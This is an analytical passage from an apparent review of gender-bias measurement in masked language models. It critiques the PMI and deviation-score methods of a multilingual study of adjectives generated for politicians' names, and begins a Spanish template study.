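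Surveys define DisCo differently. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) defines it as the average number of predictions that two groups do not share, with no significance test. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) lists the chi-squared version and calls it "interpretable and rigorous", a description that fits the test on each word better than the final count.

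Even with the original scoring, the choice of names can change which model looks less gendered. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, used lists of 300 American and 300 Indian names to run the 2020 count on multilingual BERT and on MuRIL, a model of the same design trained on more Indian text. MuRIL appeared less gendered than multilingual BERT when tested with the American names, but the Indian names, which it had learned to recognize better, revealed more stereotyped associations in it.

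## From politicians' names to deviation scores

Google's DisCo test uses first names and produces a single number. Stańczak and colleagues gave their models the full names of real politicians and scored every adjective to show which words go with which gender and how strongly. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) and the deviation score that Hoyle and colleagues had developed for books. On both, the top words for men score far lower than the top words for women. Stańczak and colleagues took the low deviation scores of the men's words to mean that models also use those words for women. Part of the gap may instead come from the data, which contain more than four men for every woman.

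### A quarter of a million politicians

Stańczak and colleagues kept politicians with a recorded gender and a date of birth before 2001. They retrieved the politicians' names from Wikidata in seven languages, though not every name was available in every language. About 1% of the politicians had no recorded gender (3% in the Chinese data).

| Language | Men | Women | Other | Men per woman | Query |
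|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 206,526 | 44,962 | 67 | 4.6 | name [blank] |
| Chinese | 207,713 | 45,683 | 67 | 4.5 | [blank] name |
| English | 206,493 | 44,703 | 66 | 4.6 | [blank] name |
| French | 233,598 | 53,437 | 67 | 4.4 | name [blank] |
| Hindi | 206,778 | 44,958 | 67 | 4.6 | [blank] name |
| Russian | 208,982 | 45,277 | 67 | 4.6 | [blank] name |
| Spanish | 226,492 | 50,888 | 67 | 4.5 | name [blank] |

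Wikidata had 12 gender labels for these politicians, but the researchers dropped "male organism" and "female organism" because they belonged to animals that had run for election. They counted "cisgender female" as female and put everyone who was neither male nor female into a third group, which they called non-binary. Stańczak's doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2023), reprints the study and breaks down the third group. Of its 67 members, 55 are transgender women, 4 are transgender men, and only 4 have the label "non-binary" in Wikidata. The group's name therefore doesn't describe most of its members, and the study's female group doesn't include transgender women. The researchers calculated PMI for all three groups, but they calculated deviation scores only for men and women because the third group is so small.

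Anyone can edit Wikidata, so it may contain errors. Stańczak and colleagues argue that a few errors do no harm because their study looks at overall trends, not individual politicians. That is reasonable for random errors, but it doesn't apply to systematic differences. For example, they note that a smaller share of notable women than of notable men have a Wikipedia page, and that the women's pages are shorter. The women's names may therefore differ from the men's in more than gender.

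### The models

The study covers 11 versions of English models and 6 of multilingual ones, ranging from 11 million to 570 million parameters.

| Model | Versions | Language | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | English | Wikipedia, books |
| ALBERT | 4 | English | Wikipedia, books |
| RoBERTa | 2 | English | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages, stories |
| XLNet | 2 | English | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages |
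| BERTweet | 1 | English | Tweets |
| Multilingual BERT | 2 | Many | Wikipedia |
| XLM | 2 | Many | Wikipedia |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 2 | Many | Web pages |

XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders instead of filling blanks, so it is not strictly a masked language model. It can still use the words on both sides of a gap, as the query requires.

The researchers assume that the politicians' names appeared in the models' training data because, they say, every model except BERTweet was trained on Wikipedia. But in their overview of the models, they list only Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as XLM-RoBERTa's training data. For that model, the assumption depends on how many of the politicians appear on ordinary web pages.

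### A query without a sentence

Stańczak and colleagues compare their method to a word-association questionnaire, in which the model receives a name and answers with the words it most strongly associates with it. In English the query is "[blank] Narendra Modi", with nothing else around it. The blank comes first in languages that put adjectives before nouns and last in those that put them after, so a French or Spanish query has the form "Narendra Modi [blank]". (At least one online copy of the article prints the template as "black person". This is an error for "blank person", the form in the thesis.)

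The obvious alternative, "[name] is [blank]", would have made the languages hard to compare. English "is" covers both lasting traits and passing states, while a Spanish template has to use *ser* for traits or *estar* for states. A difference between the English and Spanish results could then come from the templates.

The researchers also considered using real sentences. In the study's 2021 preprint, they describe taking a sentence in which an adjective describes a person, then replacing the adjective with a blank and the person with a politician's name. They rejected this because the other words in the sentence would influence the model's answer. In the published article, they also mention changing one property of a real sentence and measuring the effect on the model's word choice, but this would have taken too much computing time for so many names.

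A drawback of leaving out the sentence is that "[blank] Narendra Modi" doesn't indicate that the blank should be filled with a description. A title, a first name or the end of a previous sentence would fit just as well as an adjective, and the models did predict many kinds of words.

### Keeping the adjectives

Software for labelling parts of speech normally does this kind of sorting by using the neighbouring words. For example, it labels "light" as an adjective in "a light meal" and a noun in "turn on the light". A single word beside a name provides very little context, so Stańczak and colleagues instead checked each word against Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in many languages. They also kept verbs, but only the adjectives matter here.

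A word list can't show that the model used a word as an adjective, only that someone once did. The study's top adjectives for men include "out", "like", "support" and "socially", none of which naturally describes a politician.

Outside English, models sometimes couldn't produce as many as 100 adjectives per name, the cutoff for generation. According to the thesis, multilingual BERT produced a total of 53 different adjectives in Chinese, for men and women alike. If the researchers kept up to 100 adjectives for each name, every Chinese politician received the same 53. In that case, counting words can't reveal any difference between men and women, although the probabilities the model assigned to those words might still differ.

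It is not entirely clear whether the study uses the probabilities that the language model gave to the words. The preprint's formula for the deviation scores weights each word by its probability. The published article instead describes the data as a list of observations, each consisting of a word, a gender and a name. Every observation counts the same on that description, so a politician's most probable adjective would have no more influence than the twentieth.

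### Pointwise mutual information

PMI compares how common a word is with one gender to how common it is overall:

PMI(w, g) = ln( p(w | g) / p(w) )

Here p(w | g) is the word's share of all words generated for people of gender g, and p(w) is its share of all words generated for people of any gender. PMI is zero if the two shares are equal, positive if the word is more common for that gender than overall, and negative if it is less common.

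Suppose a model generates 20 adjectives for each of 200 women and 800 men, or 4,000 adjectives for women and 16,000 for men. "Beautiful" is among the 20 for 120 of the women and 40 of the men. It makes up 3% of the women's adjectives (120/4,000) and 0.8% of all the adjectives (160/20,000). Its PMI with women is ln(3/0.8), or 1.32. The table adds two more invented examples.

| Adjective | Women (of 200) | Men (of 800) | PMI with women | PMI with men |
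|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 120 | 40 | +1.32 | −1.16 |
| dead | 150 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| bold | 3 | 144 | −2.28 | +0.20 |

"Dead" comes up for three quarters of the women and three quarters of the men, so it scores zero, even though it is far more common than "beautiful" or "bold". "Beautiful" comes up for 60% of the women and 5% of the men, and "bold" for 18% of the men and 1.5% of the women. Each is 12 times as common with one gender as with the other, but "beautiful" scores 1.32 with women and "bold" only 0.20 with men.

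PMI values calculated directly from counts are unreliable for rare words. Stańczak and colleagues warn that these values also tend to be too high, which is one reason they fitted a statistical model as well.

### From PMI to deviation scores

That model comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*. In its simplest form, with no penalties or sentiment, the model ranks adjectives exactly as PMI does, because each adjective's deviation is its PMI plus a constant that is the same for all adjectives used with a given gender.

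The data alone can't determine this constant. If all the deviations for women rise by 2, the softmax cancels the change and the probabilities stay the same.

The ranking matches PMI only if the baseline equals each adjective's overall frequency. If the fitting procedure could also adjust the baseline, it could move part of an adjective's deviation into the baseline without changing any probability, and this could change the ranking. The published article is ambiguous about whether the baseline is fitted. It introduces the baseline as one of the model's parameters but omits it from the list of learned parameters.

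The second consequence is that the link to PMI holds within each gender separately, because the constant for women can differ from the constant for men. The proof therefore justifies ranking "beautiful" above "dead" for women. When the researchers call the men's scores low, they are comparing the size of those scores with the women's, which the proof doesn't justify.

The full model adds latent sentiment and an L1 penalty, which guards against rare words, to PMI. Hoyle and colleagues applied the penalty only to the adjectives' deviations, while Stańczak and colleagues also applied it to the parameters for how common each sentiment and each gender is.

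With latent sentiment, an adjective has up to three scores per gender and can appear in more than one list. In the English results for women, "pregnant" is among the top positive words (3.1) and the top neutral words (3.0), while "divorced" is listed as both negative (3.4) and neutral (2.9). Hoyle and colleagues required every deviation to be zero or higher, because a negative score for "pregnant" under one sentiment could otherwise cancel out a positive score under another. Their results were largely the same without this rule.

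Gender is the only feature in the politicians' version, so it can't attribute an adjective to a person's role, as the model for books could. If "bolshevik" suits the politicians of one country and period, and most of them were men, the model can only reflect this in the scores for men.

The sentiment scores depend on the quality of the lexicons. A large merged lexicon already existed for English. For the other six languages, the researchers merged several smaller ones and tested the results by classifying whole texts from the average sentiment of their words. The Arabic lexicon did best, scoring 83 out of 100, slightly better than a program trained on labelled texts. The French lexicon scored 73, compared with 97 for a trained program, and the Spanish one scored only 55, though the trained program scored 51. The researchers regard these figures as a lower limit on how accurately the lexicons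 rate single words. That is doubtful, because errors on individual words can cancel out when a program averages over a whole text, but not when each adjective is rated on its own.

Readers who want to reproduce the study should watch out for the names of the two penalty weights, α and β. In the published article's formula, α multiplies the sentiment penalty and β multiplies the L1 penalty. The text of the same article gives the weights the other way round, with α for L1 and β for sentiment:

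| Weight in the text | Penalty | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| α | L1 (size of the deviations) | 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 |
| β | Sentiment (distance from the lexicon) | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 |

The text is almost certainly right, since it agrees with the preprint and with the original study of books. Anyone who used the formula with these values would give the L1 penalty a weight of up to 100, which is enough to push practically every deviation to zero. They would also sometimes switch off the sentiment penalty.

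To check the model, the researchers measured how far its sentiment classes were from the lexicon after fitting. A small distance shows that the class called "positive" contains words that are positive in the lexicon. The check doesn't test whether the gender scores are right.

### A ceiling on PMI

In the example above, "bold" scored only 0.20 with men although it was just as one-sided as "beautiful". The reason is that PMI has a maximum, and the maximum depends on the size of the group. The definition of PMI can also take this form:

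PMI(w, g) = ln( p(g | w) / p(g) )

Here p(g | w) is the share of word w's occurrences that are generated for gender g, and p(g) is that gender's share of all generated words. The largest possible value of p(g | w) is 1, reached when the word is generated only for that gender, so PMI can't exceed ln(1/p(g)) = −ln p(g).

If every politician receives the same number of words, each gender's share of the words equals its share of the names. The English data contain 251,262 names:

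| Group | Names | Share | Highest possible PMI | Highest PMI in the published table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44,703 | 17.8% | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| Men | 206,493 | 82.2% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Other | 66 | 0.03% | 8.24 | 5.8 |

Stańczak and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it needs only their definition of PMI and their name counts. The ceilings for the other six languages are almost the same, at 1.68 to 1.73 for women and 0.20 to 0.21 for men.

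The maximum for men is low because men make up 82% of the data. A word that models use only for men can be at most 1.22 times as common with men as it is overall, while a word used only for women can be up to 5.6 times as common with women as it is overall.

After rounding, the highest published PMI values for men and women are the maximum possible. "Capitalist" has a PMI of 0.2 with men and "blonde" has a PMI of 1.7 with women, yet "capitalist" is more exclusive to one gender. The table also gives each word's PMI with the opposite gender, which implies that about 99% of the occurrences of "capitalist" are with men, while about 91% of the occurrences of "blonde" are with women.

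The third group has the opposite problem. Its ceiling is so high that a single occurrence can produce a very high score. If a word came up 12 times, once for one of the 66 people, its PMI with that group would be about 5.8. The highest published PMI for this group, for the word "smaller", is also 5.8. The article doesn't give the number of occurrences, but it says the group is probably too small to show a pattern.

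The published figures allow a rough check on the assumption of equal numbers of words. Multiplying women's share of the names by exp(PMI) gives the share of a word's occurrences that are with women. This share and the equivalent one for men should add up to about 100%. They do for "beautiful" (80% and 20%), but they add up to only 79% for "pregnant" and to 110% for "dreadful", which is more than rounding can explain. The table combines 11 models, and the researchers don't explain how. The ceilings are therefore close approximations for this table, not exact limits.

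### Comparing the two genders directly

Subtracting a word's PMI with men from its PMI with women avoids the ceiling. The word's overall frequency cancels out, and what remains is the logarithm of how many times more common the word is with women than with men. Stańczak and colleagues chose the 15 adjectives in their PMI table by this difference, although they print only the two separate values. These are five of them:

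| Adjective | PMI with women | PMI with men | Difference | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | 3.9 | 49 times as common with women |
| pregnant | 1.4 | −2.5 | 3.9 | 49 times as common with women |
| beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | 2.9 | 18 times as common with women |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 | −3.2 | 25 times as common with men |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | −3.6 | 37 times as common with men |

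Measured this way, the gap between 0.2 and 1.7 nearly disappears. "Capitalist" is linked to men almost as strongly as "blonde" is to women, and more strongly than "beautiful" is.

Still, 13 of the 15 adjectives in the table are associated with women. Since the difference has no upper limit, this is some evidence that the models generate more adjectives specific to women than to men.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the imbalance also affects which words can have a score. If a word never occurs with women, its PMI with women is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and the researchers don't say what they did with such words. If they left them out, a men's word as one-sided as "capitalist" would occur about 170 times with men for every time it occurred with a woman, so only a fairly common word would be likely to get a score. An equally one-sided women's word would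 occur with a man once for every 8 times it occurred with a woman, so many more women's words would get a score.

### Why the deviation scores for men are low

The deviation scores show the same kind of gap. In the combined results for English models, the top ten adjectives in each sentiment category have scores between 2.9 and 3.4 for women and between 1.0 and 1.5 for men. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that words linked to male politicians are also often used for female politicians, but that words linked to female politicians are not often used for male ones. Their examples from the multilingual models are "dead" and "designated", which are more strongly linked to men but are still often generated for women.

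Male politicians may well be the default in the models' training text, so that general political vocabulary is used with everyone and special words only with women. But men would probably also get a low score if the models treated the two genders in exactly mirrored ways, because there are more men.

The invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that all deviations have to be zero or higher, as in the study of books, that the penalty keeps them as small as possible without changing the fit, and that no other word has a lower PMI than those in the example. The lowest score for each gender then becomes zero. For women this means adding 2.28 to every PMI, and for men adding 1.16:

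| Adjective | Deviation for women | Deviation for men |
|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 3.60 | 0 |
| dead | 2.28 | 1.16 |
| bold | 0 | 1.37 |

The top word for women now scores 3.60 and the top word for men 1.37, although each is 12 times as common with its own gender as with the other. With 500 women and 500 men and the same percentages, both would score 2.48, so the gap comes entirely from the unequal numbers of women and men.

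The resemblance to the published scores is a coincidence, since a ratio other than 12 would have given different numbers. The example also doesn't prove that the imbalance had this effect in the study. The real model splits each score by sentiment and applies penalties that change the fit, and the published article doesn't say whether it kept the rule against negative deviations. The published scores are also well above the PMI ceilings of 1.73 and 0.20, so those ceilings don't apply to them directly. Nobody has shown how much of the gap in the latent-sentiment scores comes from the number of men.

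The Spanish results suggest that the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The Spanish data have almost the same ratio of men to women as the English data, but the gap is smaller, with the top ten adjectives under each sentiment scoring between 1.8 and 2.2 for women and between 0.6 and 1.2 for men. The generation cutoff may explain the difference between the languages. Keeping 100 adjectives per name in Spanish instead of 20 gives men and women more words in common, which brings the scores closer together.

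The researchers could easily test this directly by drawing 44,703 men at random from the English list, rerunning the analysis with equal numbers, and repeating this for several draws. The PMI ceiling would then be 0.69 for both genders. If the top adjectives for men still had much lower deviation scores than those for women, the number of men could not be the reason.

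## What the 100 most gendered adjectives showed about politicians

Deviation scores depend partly on how many men and women are in the data, but the top-ranked words can still show what the differences are about. Stańczak and colleagues compared the tone and subject matter of the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender. The men's adjectives were more often negative than the women's in English, but the reverse was true in most of the other languages.

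### The English and Spanish lists

These are the first six adjectives on each English list, averaged over 11 models:

| Sentiment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | beautiful 3.2, lovely 3.1, beloved 3.1, sweet 3.1, pregnant 3.1, female 3.0 | bold 1.4, vital 1.4, renowned 1.4, mighty 1.4, modest 1.4, independent 1.4 |
| Negative | divorced 3.4, bella 3.2, fragile 3.2, women 3.1, couple 3.0, mere 2.9 | stolen 1.5, American 1.4, forbidden 1.4, first 1.4, undergraduate 1.4, fascist 1.4 |
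| Neutral | bella 3.1, women 3.0, misty 3.0, maternal 3.0, pregnant 3.0, agriculture 3.0 | based 1.2, archeological 1.2, hilly 1.1, variable 1.1, embroider 1.1, Filipino 1.1 |

Many of the words generated for women are about looks, marriage and motherhood, while the positive words for men are about character and standing. The neutral words for men have no obvious theme. "Bella" is probably a first name that the models put in front of the politician's own name.

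The Spanish lists come from the multilingual models (translated here):

| Sentiment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | patient 2.2, active 2.1, sweet 2.0, brilliant 2.0, friend 2.0, optimal 1.9 | free of charge 1.2, enterprising 1.2, extraordinary 1.2, defend 1.2, patient 1.2, better 1.1 |
| Negative | childish 1.9, rival 1.9, girl 1.9, founder 1.9, cold 1.9, murderer 1.8 | destroy 1.0, cruel 1.0, worse 1.0, impossible 1.0, vulgar 1.0, dead 0.9 |
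| Neutral | pregnant 1.8, urban 1.8, unique 1.8, magical 1.8, accused 1.8, painted 1.8 | specialist 0.6, edited 0.6, hoisted 0.6, buried 0.6, certain 0.6, included 0.6 |

In the Spanish list, only one of the ten positive words for women, "bonito" (pretty), is clearly about looks. This doesn't fit Stańczak and colleagues' claim that positive words for women in the multilingual models are mostly about appearance. Four of the women's words ("chica", "fundadora", "protegida" and "amiga") are feminine forms that reducing words to lemmas should have removed or merged with the masculine, so their link with women may be grammatical.

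"Paciente" (patient) and "mejor" (better) are on the positive lists for both women and men, even though the lists are meant to show gendered words. This can happen because the score reflects tone as well as gender. It compares a word's frequency among, say, the positive words for women with its frequency among all words for everyone. Suppose "mejor" is equally common for both genders, a third of all the words are positive, and the statistical model treats "mejor" as always positive. Its share of the positive words is then three times its share of all words, so its deviation is ln 3, or about 1.1, for both men and women. The top ten positive words for men in Spanish score 1.1 or 1.2. Each score includes an unknown constant, so they can't be compared precisely with this example, but some of these words may have no link with men.

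For the other languages, Stańczak and colleagues give examples instead of full lists. By PMI, "beautiful" and "sweet" are associated with women in English, French and Chinese, and "attentive" is in Russian. "Knowledgeable" and "serious" are associated with men, as is "prophetic" in Arabic. By deviation score, positive words for men also include "successful" (Arabic) and "rich" (Arabic and Russian), and negative ones include "difficult" (Chinese and Russian).

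The University of Copenhagen's press office made broader claims in *Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians* (2021), an article based on preliminary results. It reported that the models often suggest words about appearance and family for women in all six languages the article covers, including Spanish. Isabelle Augenstein, one of the researchers, also named "militant" as a word the models associate with men. In the published table for English, "militant" has a PMI of 0.0 with men and −0.3 with women, so it is only about 1.3 times as common with men.

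### Sorting the words by meaning

For English, Stańczak and colleagues sorted the adjectives into the 13 supersenses that *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* had used for books. They compared the top 100 adjectives for men with the top 100 for women using the same permutation test, which is based on random splits of the words. Because there are 13 supersenses, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/13, or about 0.004.

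Two differences were statistically significant in some of the models. The negative adjectives generated for men were more often about feeling (such as "angry") than those for women, and the positive ones were more often about the mind (such as "intelligent"). The correction for multiple tests accounts for the 13 classes of adjective but not for the number of models or sentiments. If the researchers tested every class for three sentiments in 11 models, they ran 429 tests, and one or two would be significant by chance.

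In the books, adjectives for women were more often about the body and about feeling. Stańczak and colleagues report no significant difference for the body class, even though "beautiful", "lovely" and "blonde" are among the top words for women. The study's best-known finding, that models describe female politicians by their looks, therefore comes from reading the word lists, not from this test.

No comparable set of classes was available for the other languages, so the researchers took each word's vector from the language model's last layer and clustered the words with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Every language had clusters of nationalities, such as a French cluster for men that contained "franc", "arabe", "italien", "turc" and "serbe". Every language also had clusters with words typical of women, such as "beautiful". Yet men and women were represented about equally across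 the clusters. Because this analysis included all the generated adjectives, not only the 100 most gendered, the result suggests that the models generate mostly the same kinds of words for both genders.

### Building the sentiment lexicons

To compare tone in languages other than English, the researchers combined three multilingual sentiment lexicons with one to three made for each language, using the same method as for the merged English lexicon. One of the Chinese sources was a dictionary for financial social media, where words may have a different tone than in politics.

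Adding more lexicons improved the result in every language except Hindi, where two of the multilingual lexicons performed so badly that the researchers replaced them with two Hindi ones.

The preprint by Stańczak and colleagues reports these test results for classifying whole texts. The Hindi scores are accuracy, and the others are F1, which penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones.

| Language | Lexicons merged | Test texts | Merged lexicon | Program trained on labelled texts |
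|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 93,700 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Chinese | 5 | 30,000 | 78.2 | 87.12 |
| French | 5 | 200,000 | 72.8 | 97.36 |
| Hindi | 3 | 4,705 | 63.5 | 75.71 |
| Russian | 4 | 8,263 | 67.0 | 70.00 |
| Spanish | 6 | 1,474 | 54.8 | 50.7 |

In the preprint, the researchers report "no major performance difference" between the two columns of scores, although the French gap is almost 25 points. In the journal article, they acknowledge the drops in French, Hindi and Chinese. The Spanish word lists may also contain errors, since the negative list for women includes "fundadora" (founder), "biológico" (biological) and "magnético" (magnetic).

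Such errors matter less for comparing men with women than for comparing languages, because a lexicon that rates too many words as positive raises the figures for both genders. But errors in the ratings of words that models mainly use for women also distort the comparison between genders.

### More negative words for men in English

The researchers calculated what share of each gender's top 100 was positive, negative or neutral, and used an analysis of variance to see how the shares varied between models. This method starts from a baseline, here the base version of ALBERT, and estimates how many points to add or subtract for a different architecture or size. Adding up the published estimates gives these shares for base-size models:

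| Architecture | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 39% | 28% | 21% | 28% |
| BERT | 37% | 28% | 21% | 27% |
| BERTweet | 45% | 29% | 21% | 27% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 29% | 21% | 27% |
| XLNet | 50% | 37% | 22% | 24% |

The men's adjectives are more negative by 16 points in BERTweet but by only 1 point in RoBERTa. BERTweet was trained on tweets, which might explain its result, but Stańczak and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training text. The shares of positive words vary much less, and the men's positive share does not differ significantly between architectures overall (p = 0.14).

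These estimates compare models with each other; to compare men with women, the researchers tested each model separately. In the preprint, they used a significance threshold of 0.05/3, to allow for three sentiments, and called the greater negativity towards men significant. In the journal article, they used a looser threshold of 0.05 and said only that the pattern held "across most language models".

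They doubt that the models are really more hostile to men. They argue that women's lists contain strongly positive words, such as "beloved", while men's deviation scores are so low that fairly neutral words appear on the negative list. The top ten negative words for men include "American", "first", "undergraduate" and even "great", which supports this explanation.

### A different pattern in other languages

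The multilingual models gave different results depending on the language. This table adds up the published estimates for the base version of multilingual BERT:

| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |
| English | 40% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
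| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |

English is the only language in which the adjectives for male politicians are clearly more negative than those for female politicians. The adjectives for women are less positive than those for men in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. In Russian, the adjectives for women are both more positive and slightly more negative, and in Chinese the researchers found no significant pattern.

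The published French results contain two errors. The estimate for women's positive words is −0.350, which would put French women's positive share slightly below zero. The changes in the three shares have to cancel out, so the correct value must be −0.035, which this report uses. Stańczak and colleagues also write that French words were often more negative for men, but their estimates imply the opposite.

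The share of negative adjectives also varied with the model's architecture. For men, it was 2.0 percentage points lower in XLM than in multilingual BERT, and 5.7 points lower in XLM-RoBERTa. For women, the differences were smaller, at 1.3 and 1.4 points.

The differences between languages are often larger than those between genders. Positive words make up 48% of the men's list in Spanish and 18% in English. Some of that gap may come from the lexicons or from the different generation cutoffs, so the gap doesn't show that Spanish-language text is more positive about politicians. *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers newer models, also concludes that gender bias depends on the language, as well as on the model and the type of stereotype.

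People writing in English on Reddit don't show the same tilt against men. *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* (2021) compared 7.2 million comments about male politicians with about 981,000 about female ones. The average valence, or pleasantness, of the words was 0.325 for men and 0.314 for women, a negligible difference in men's favour (effect size 0.05). However, these figures average over the words of ordinary comments, while the top 100 adjectives are the ones that differ most by gender.

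### The effect of model size

Earlier research had found more gender bias in larger models. Stańczak and colleagues found no such trend overall, but six of their estimates for size were significant:

| Models | Size, compared with base | Share of words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | large | Negative, women | +3.5 |
| English | large | Neutral, women | −2.8 |
| English | xxlarge | Negative, men | +10.4 |
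| English | xxlarge | Neutral, men | −10.8 |
| English | xxlarge | Positive, women | −1.7 |
| Multilingual | large | Positive, men | −1.3 |

At the xxlarge size, the negative share rises to 49% for men and 30% for women, and the gap between the genders grows from 11 points to 20. But ALBERT is the only architecture with an xxlarge version, so this result comes from one model. That model has 223 million parameters, fewer than the 340 million in the large version of BERT. At the large size, the gap in negative words shrinks to about 7 points. The study therefore gives little reason to expect more bias from a larger model, but it doesn't show that size never matters.

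### Fame, nationality and age

In the thesis, Stańczak describes three further experiments, all of which compare the average share of negative words in smaller groups of politicians.

The first analysis used the 10,000 politicians in each language mentioned most often in Wikipedia articles. If models pick up hostility from the text around famous names, they should generate more negative words for these politicians, but the researchers found no difference from the full set. The second analysis used politicians from countries where the language is official. It also found no general difference, although the English words for these politicians tended to be more negative, perhaps because politicians from English-speaking countries are better known. The third split the politicians by birth date at 1 January 1946, the start of the baby boom, and found no difference between the older and younger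 groups.

These null results are only about negativity. The words for younger women could have shifted from marriage to politics without changing the share of negative words.

### A top 100 from 30 words

Comparing the top 100 adjectives makes sense only if the model generated many more than 100. The preprint's counts show that several models did not. These are the numbers of different adjectives that each multilingual model generated for men and for women:

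| Model | Hindi, men / women | Chinese, men / women | Spanish, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, cased | 85 / 85 | 53 / 53 | 485 / 484 |
| Multilingual BERT, uncased | 30 / 30 | 53 / 53 | 432 / 426 |
| XLM base | 183 / 183 | 319 / 317 | 1,031 / 1,026 |
| XLM large | 130 / 130 | 149 / 149 | 403 / 403 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 343 / 314 | 404 / 363 | 481 / 470 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 345 / 307 | 407 / 388 | 481 / 469 |

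The uncased version of multilingual BERT, which ignores capital letters, had only 30 Hindi adjectives available. As with the 53 Chinese ones, every politician presumably received all of them, so the "top 100" lists for men and women contain the same 30 words, possibly in a different order. Order doesn't affect the share of negative words, so that share must be the same for both genders, even if the model treats them differently.

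The L1 penalty tends to make some deviations exactly zero. If Stańczak and colleagues dropped the adjectives with zero deviation, each gender would keep only some of the 30 words, and the two lists could differ. They don't say whether they did this, and the lists would still be far shorter than 100 words.

The problem is milder when a model generates between 100 and 200 adjectives, but some overlap between the two lists is still unavoidable. XLM large generated 130 Hindi adjectives for each gender. If these are the same 130 words, two lists of 100 must share at least 70 of them, so the shares of negative words can differ by at most 30 percentage points. Of the 42 combinations of language and multilingual model, 4 have fewer than 100 adjectives and another 7 have between 100 and 200.

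The generation cutoff also hides differences before any ranking. In Hindi, each politician received 100 of 130 adjectives, more than three quarters of the vocabulary, so nearly every adjective came up for nearly every politician. In English, the cased version of multilingual BERT generated at least 714 adjectives and each politician received 20 of them, or less than 3%, which makes a preference for one gender much easier to detect.

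For Hindi, the analysis of variance implies that 30% of multilingual BERT's top words for men and 35% for women are negative. Unless the researchers dropped some words, the true shares for men and women must be equal in both versions of that model. The estimates differ because the analysis assumes that changing the language has the same effect in every model, and other models had vocabularies large enough to allow a difference. The study found no significant pattern in Chinese, but two of the six models could not have shown one.

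## Adjective categories in Spanish and Slavic models

Stańczak and colleagues sorted only English adjectives into classes of meaning. In *MarIA and BETO are sexist*, Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2023) sorted Spanish adjectives by hand. In nearly all of the 20 models they tested, adjectives about the body were associated more with women. However, part of their scoring has two possible interpretations, which affects what this result means.

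### Twelve pairs of subjects

The researchers found 26 masked models for Spanish on Hugging Face and dropped the six that produced non-Spanish words or word fragments. The remaining 20 include BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, and two sizes of MarIA, which its developers trained on an archive of Spanish web pages. Seven are versions of a single model, BERTIN, so the models are not all independent.

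The test uses pronouns and nouns instead of names. There are 12 pairs: he and she, and the male and female words for child, parent, sibling, grandparent, professor, schoolteacher, salesperson, doctor, boss, pupil and neighbour. Each goes into eight templates:

| Template | Translation |
|---|---|
| Él es [blank] | He is [blank] |
| Él parece ser [blank] | He seems to be [blank] |
| Él es el más [blank] | He is the most [blank] |
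| Él se considera [blank] | He considers himself [blank] |
| Él se considera muy [blank] | He considers himself very [blank] |
| Él ha conseguido el trabajo ya que es muy [blank] | He got the job because he is very [blank] |
| Desde que lo conozco siempre ha sido muy [blank] | Ever since I have known him he has been very [blank] |
| Él es una persona [blank] | He is a [blank] person |

The last template comes from the article's appendix, which lists every sentence. The main text instead has "Lo describiría como [blank]" (I would describe him as [blank]).

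Templates that need a verb for "to be" use *ser*, the verb for lasting traits. With 96 sentences per gender and a generation cutoff of 10, each model produces 960 words for men and 960 for women, so the test avoids the imbalance in the politicians' data.

A tagging program then picked out the adjectives. They made up about 91% of the words from the MMG model, but about a quarter of those from RoBERTalex, a model trained on legal texts. They made up 89% of the words from the smaller MarIA model and 57% of those from the larger one. Adjective counts also differ by gender. ALBERTI, a model trained on poetry, produced 650 adjectives for men and 743 for women.

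### Adjectives that agree with the person

Many Spanish adjectives take different endings for men and women, so researchers have to reduce them to lemmas before comparing word lists.

Garrido-Muñoz (2022), in *Analysis, Detection and Mitigation of Biases in Deep Learning Language Models*, published the model's words for "El chico es [blank]" and "La chica es [blank]" (the boy is, the girl is):

| Position | Boy | Probability | Girl | Probability |
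|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guapo | 6.4% | preciosa | 14.2% |
| 2 | genial | 3.9% | guapa | 4.4% |
| 3 | buenísimo | 3.5% | hermosa | 4.0% |
| 4 | encantador | 3.2% | espectacular | 3.9% |
| 5 | precioso | 2.5% | encantadora | 3.1% |
| 6 | perfecto | 2.2% | buenísima | 2.4% |
| 7 | espectacular | 2.2% | impresionante | 2.3% |
| 8 | impresionante | 2.1% | genial | 2.0% |
| 9 | estupendo | 1.6% | estupenda | 1.7% |
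| 10 | bueno | 1.5% | maravillosa | 1.6% |

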